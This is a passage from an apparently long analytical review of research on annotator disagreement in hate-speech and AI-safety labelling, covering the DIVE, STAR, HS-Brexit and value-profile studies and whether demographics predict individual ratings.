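Opt-ICL, which won both tasks, used a large language model. To predict a person's label, it put as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. But another team, McMaster, found nationality and ethnicity useful for a smaller model.

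All three top systems in 2025 predicted individual labels first and then derived soft labels from them. Their success suggests that iLab, which had used the same strategy, ranked low because of its implementation or data rather than the strategy itself. The comparison is indirect, though, because the models, datasets and measures had all changed.

Predicting individual annotators' labels was still difficult when there were many annotators. On the irony data, with 506 annotators, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. No other system was significantly better than the baseline. On the entailment data, which had only four annotators, the best system, twinhter, reduced the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. It also had access to the annotators' written explanations, which most abuse datasets don't include.

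Every annotator in the 2025 test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a model can predict the views of someone new. A deployed abuse filter would have to do that to serve people outside the annotator pool.

### What HS-Brexit's soft labels leave out

HS-Brexit shows why it matters who gave which label. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever all three Muslim immigrants gave one label and all three control annotators gave the other, the immigrants were the ones who labelled the tweet as hate. Many of these tweets contained hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists.

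The soft label for each of these tweets is 50% "hate", the same as for a tweet that split opinion within both groups. A model could get the groups backwards, predicting that the control group saw hate and the immigrants did not, and still get the best possible cross-entropy score of 0.69. Under a measure of individual predictions, all six labels would be wrong. The hard label is worse still, because the organisers decided at random whether a tied tweet counted as hate speech.

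SafeWebUH, the team that came ninth on this dataset, improved its results by giving its model each annotator's group. This suggests that group membership was informative, at least for these six people. However, three annotators can't represent Muslim immigrants in general, and the one-way pattern doesn't prove that the immigrants were right. The same pattern would appear if they had a lower threshold for calling a tweet hateful.

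### Whether hate is a matter of opinion

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object to treating every annotator's view of hate speech as equally valid. Cercas Curry and Abercrombie had created ConvAbuse with Rieser, but she was not an author of this paper. The three had already raised the objection at the NLPerspectives workshop, whose *Programme (2023)* lists their talk "No Two Sides".

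Their argument depends on separating hate from offence. Offence is a personal reaction. An American, for example, is more likely than a European to be offended by the burning of a US flag. Sexism and racism, by contrast, rely on stereotypes that a society shares. Researchers can observe and catalogue those stereotypes, so whether a message contains one does not depend on any one reader's reaction. "Women need to be protected" expresses a stereotype even if an annotator considers it a compliment.

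On this view, annotators who disagree about hate often differ in their ability to recognise it. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a study in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Some people may also recognise a prejudice but avoid labelling it because they share it and don't want to be called prejudiced. In either case, a soft label gives an annotation that misses a stereotype the same weight as a correct one.

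They recommend labelling offence and hate separately, and asking annotators whether a message refers to a stereotype about a group instead of whether it is hateful. They also want researchers to recruit subject experts or people with relevant experience, and to let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge an item. But they admit that social norms have fuzzy boundaries, that belonging to the targeted group may not be enough, and that researchers may be unable to find the right annotators for every item.

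The replies are mostly indirect. The introduction to *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* and Frenda's call for the 2026 edition both still list abuse detection among the tasks on which several views "may be equally valid". Abercrombie helped to organise both editions. "Abuse" covers offence as well as hate, so the wording doesn't strictly contradict *Subjective Isms?*, but it leaves out the distinction argued for in that paper. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates valid differences of view from errors caused by misinformation, misread guidelines or lapses of attention. Missing a racist stereotype out of ignorance would arguably count as such an error, which would concede part of the objection.

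Vitsakis and colleagues had offered a better answer a year before the paper appeared. They wanted to keep individual views so that decision makers could amplify those of the people affected, for example in data on gender-based violence. Keeping every label doesn't require weighting them equally. Anyone who wants to follow the immigrants' judgement on HS-Brexit needs the individual labels and the group information, because neither the hard label nor the soft label shows how the immigrants labelled an item. The objection is therefore strong against soft labels for hate speech, but not against keeping the annotators' labels.

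Expertise and experience don't remove the disagreement. The gender studies students who labelled ConvAbuse still disagreed about what counts as sexist. In ArMIS, the moderate woman and the liberal woman who labelled the tweets both belong to the group that sexism targets, so if they disagree about a tweet, a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one judgement.

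## Who rates safety: diverse raters, policy raters and automatic classifiers

To judge whether its AI system's output is safe, a company can use policy raters, who learn to apply its written rules, or an automatic classifier. It can also ask the people whom the output might hurt, or a broad cross-section of the public. Rieser and her colleagues at Google have studied how much safety ratings depend on this choice.

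### Asking the people a message targets

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, including Rieser (2024), studied red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output, and matched annotators to the groups that the attacks targeted. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, each trying to make it break one rule of a safety policy. If the task was to elicit hate speech about Black women, Black women judged the result. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged conversations in their own fields.

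Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third annotator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers call this arbitration. They kept all three ratings but also wanted a considered verdict, because red teaming has to end in a clear safety recommendation.

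To test the matching, they also had outsiders rate some of the attacks on particular groups. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is uncertain. The paper's text gives 30% and its table gives 39%, but neither can be the average of the table's figures for hate speech and stereotypes, which are both 41%. The difference between insiders and outsiders was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Only 17% of these conversations had ratings from both insiders and outsiders, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

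In their written reasons, members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass. Other disputes were about the rules, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype counts as a violation, and better instructions could settle those. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, but Weidinger and colleagues did not compare the arbitrated ratings with a simple average.

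Matching works best if the members of a group agree, but they may not. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that their targets have reclaimed, describes communities' attitudes to such language as varied.

### DIVE: 30 groups and 1,000 images

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited a balanced pool of annotators and asked all of them about every kind of harm. Rieser is one of the 13 authors. Their dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), contains 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image a generator made from it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Of these pairs, 450 concern bias (one prompt is "a group of typical scientists"), 300 sexual content and 250 violence.

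The researchers combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities to get 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. The age groups were GenZ (18 to 27), Millennial (28 to 43) and GenX (44 and over). All the annotators had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English and have some education beyond school, so they were diverse only within those limits.

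Each person judged about 50 pairs on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), answering how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful others would find it. They could also answer "unsure", name the type of harm and leave a comment. Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) gives 20 to 30 ratings per pair, but the totals in the paper work out at about 32 ratings per pair, which came from 20 to 30 of the groups.

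According to the card, 707 people took part and the researchers kept 637 for their analysis. They flagged people who failed attention checks, worked very fast or wrote few comments, then reviewed the answers by hand. They also flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. This rule may catch people who click without looking, but it is more likely to flag sincerely tolerant annotators than strict ones. The released data include the 70 excluded people, so other researchers can check whether excluding them changes the results.

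### How far the groups differed

Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24. The researchers had favoured disputed images, so a low score was to be expected.

They estimated the probability that a score from one group would be higher than a score from another, where 0.5 means no difference. They compared people who matched on the other demographic characteristics and had judged images on the same topic. For harm to oneself, a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, and a Black annotator gave a higher score than a White one with probability 0.57. For harm to others, the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.53.

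The largest difference between age groups in ratings of harm to oneself was 0.503, between GenZ and GenX. It was also statistically significant, but that means little with almost 32,000 ratings. Rastogi and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for each person supplying about 50 of those ratings. Without such an adjustment, a few unusually strict people can make a whole group look strict.

A group might give the same average score as everyone else and still differ on which images are harmful. The group association index is designed to detect this:

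group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else.

An index above 1 means that members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. The paper gives the index for 41 groupings, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only three remained significant: Black annotators as a whole, Black Millennials and Black GenZ annotators. The table also shows two groupings that were not significant after the correction.

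| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black GenZ | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black Millennial | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| East Asian GenX | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

This is good evidence that younger Black annotators shared a view of these images that a mixed pool would dilute. But the index is a ratio, so it doesn't show how low both numbers are. Even Black GenZ annotators agreed with each other at only 0.33, half of Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. East Asian annotators over 43 agreed with each other less than with outsiders, so it makes little sense to say they share a perspective.

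The researchers also simulated the small panels that companies typically use. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the first panel would probably flag and the second would pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black panels, there were 24 to 28 such images among the 450 bias images, or about 6%. A company that changed its panel's ethnicity would therefore get the same verdict on most images, but the changed verdicts could matter a great deal to the people depicted.

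### What policy raters and classifiers missed

Five policy raters had already judged every image for Adversarial Nibbler. Rastogi and colleagues compared the diverse raters' scores with the policy raters' majority vote and with the ratings from LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, two ready-made models that classify images as safe or unsafe. The policy raters rated 24% of the images unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. All three rated the same 307 of the 450 bias images safe and the same 16 unsafe.

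The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all had high false negative rates on bias, meaning that they passed many of the images that the diverse raters considered harmful. All three did better on sexual images, but only the policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on violent ones. The researchers conclude that current evaluations may miss harms that diverse raters catch.

The way the researchers chose the images exaggerates how often policy raters overlook bias. When they had more images on a topic than they needed, they preferred those that had split the policy raters, or those where most policy raters had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. According to the published counts, a majority of policy raters had called about 53% of the original images unsafe, compared with 24% of the selected images. No policy rater had called 366 of the 1,000 selected images unsafe.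 DIVE therefore can't be used to estimate how often policy raters overlook bias in ordinary work. The result for the two classifiers is more reliable because their ratings weren't used to select the images, though images that divide people may also be hard for classifiers.

Identifying false negatives also requires a correct answer for each image, which here came from the diverse raters. The researchers took the higher of each person's two harm scores, then used the most common result for each image. On average, about 15 people had chosen that score, fewer than half of those who rated the image. The comparison was meant to show the value of diverse views, but this method reduced them to a single label. Taking the higher score also means that an image could count as harmful because raters thought somebody else might mind it.

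The two groups were also answering different questions. The diverse raters gave their own views and the policy raters applied a rule, which Röttger and colleagues call the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. A policy rater who passes a stereotyped image may have applied the policy correctly, in which case the fault is in the policy. Or the policy raters may have come from groups that notice less bias. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate training from background, because they have no demographic information about the policy raters.

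The diverse raters were not always stricter than the policy raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a preliminary study of the same data, found that policy raters had marked many images as unsafe for violence that the diverse raters did not consider harmful.

### Whether a higher score means greater harm

One annotator may use the whole scale from 0 to 4, while another uses only the ends. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), with Rieser as last author, proposed two measures of how well a group's scores follow the severity of harm. Both measures need a reference that marks each item as safe or unsafe. This reference can come from policy raters or from all the diverse raters outside the group.

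The first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether each step up the scale signals greater harm. Suppose 20% of the images that a group scored 1 are unsafe according to the reference, compared with 40% of those it scored 2 and 35% of those it scored 3. Only the step from 1 to 2 is meaningful. The measure adds credit for rises and subtracts it for falls.

The second, weighted recall area, measures how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. For each score, it multiplies the share of unsafe items that received that score by the share of safe items that received a lower one, then adds up the products. The result is roughly the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one.

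On the DIVE data, with policy raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups could tell safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but their higher scores were the poorest guide to how bad the policy raters would think an image was. With the other diverse raters as the reference, Black groups did worst on both measures.

The ranking changed with the reference, so a low result could reflect either careless scoring or a different view of harm. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, but they also suggest selecting the most responsive people within each group to improve training data. That would keep every group in the pool while favouring the members who agree most with the reference, and it could remove the disagreement that the pool was recruited to capture.

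### What the written comments showed

The diverse raters left 5,372 comments. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, including Rieser, read them for *Just a Strange Pic* (2025) to find out what the raters had in mind when they chose a score.

The instructions told raters to concentrate on the image, but many also assessed the prompt. One wrote that "the image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is". Others treated technical flaws as harm, and one described a distorted face as "indicative of pain". Nudity sometimes distracted raters from a stereotype in the same image. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, and came up even for images that raters had marked as harmless.

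These comments complicate the comparison with policy raters. If a diverse rater gave an image a 3 because of its prompt or a badly drawn hand, a policy rater who passed the image did not necessarily miss anything. It is hard to know how often this happened, because a minority of annotators wrote a disproportionate share of the comments. A third of the annotators wrote none, and 90 wrote more than 20 each, which is at least 35% of the total.

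In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators tended to think others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The average gap between the two harm scores was 0.34 points for White annotators and 0.14 for Black annotators, and 0.36 for men and 0.22 for women.

Women and non-White annotators seem to have been more sensitive even to images that weren't about people like them. When the researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between men and women hardly changed. Removing the 200 images about race and nationality didn't change the comparison between White and non-White annotators either. This weakens the argument that annotators should be matched to targets because people react more strongly to content about their own group. It doesn't contradict *STAR*, where insiders were better at recognising hate speech in conversations.

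### Whether demographics predict a person's label

Rastogi and colleagues call demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints", but their own figures show that the proxy is loose. When a Black annotator's score is compared with a White annotator's, the Black annotator's is higher 57% of the time, counting each tie as half. If neither group tended to give higher scores, the figure would be 50%.

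*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), of which Rieser is the last author, uses two language models to predict a person's ratings. The first reads some of the person's earlier ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. The second uses that profile to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings. Demographics added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot. A preprint of the DIVE paper cites this study as evidence that demographics have strong predictive power, though the study mostly found the reverse. Sorensen and colleagues note that predicting an individual's answer assumes the person is consistent, and they cite the work on repeat labelling by Abercrombie,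 Rieser and Hovy.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Beyond Demographics*, which Rieser did not co-author. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict individual labels in five datasets, one of which covers the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, while others received an identification number.

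Demographics somewhat improved predictions for annotators already in the training data, though an annotator's ID number improved them much more. Demographics made almost no difference for new annotators. The earlier improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, so the model had been using a description like "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, with a degree" to identify an individual.

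Results from statistical analysis of the labels are more mixed. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed datasets of hateful and offensive language with a model that gives each annotator a personal baseline of strictness. In the two datasets they examined in full, no demographic characteristic or attitude had a clear effect on its own, and the wording of the text mattered more. Some combinations did have an effect. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' scores more than younger annotators' scores. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the personal baselines may explain why demographic differences found in an earlier analysis of that dataset disappeared. Some of the differences in DIVE could also disappear under such a model.

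Annotators' attitudes do not always predict their labels better than demographics do. In the pilot study *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (2024), annotators completed two established psychological surveys before labelling sexism. Their attitudes did not correlate with their labels, but their ethnicity appeared to be related.

If demographics predicted labels well, a company could save money by using a language model to simulate raters from each group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model. Without demographic information, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.02 with those of the diverse raters. When the prompt told the model to answer as, for example, a GenX Asian woman, the correlation rose to 0.23. Adding example ratings did not raise it further.

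The increase may have little to do with demographics. As printed in the paper's appendix, the prompt with demographics also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the other prompt gave the 0 to 4 range without saying which end was worse. The correlation also rose to nearly the same level for every gender, age group and ethnicity, as would be expected if the explanation of the scale had caused the increase. A stronger test would check whether the model matches Black women's ratings less well when it is told to answer as a White man.

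Newer results are not encouraging for this use of demographics. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) gave several language models demographic personas and compared their output with human labels for hate speech. The personas made the models less confident but no closer to the human labels. However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that finer-grained characteristics explain annotators' views better, and that a new training method uses them better than adding them to the text does. The method improves on other ways of using demographics, which is easier than improving on predictions from a person's own earlier labels.

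Demographics are therefore more useful for recruiting a pool of raters than for predicting how any one of them will rate. A balanced pool reduces the risk of missing a view that is more common in one group, but finding out what a group thinks about a particular image takes several raters from that group. In DIVE, each image received about one rating from each of the 30 groups, so usually only one Black GenZ woman rated any given image.
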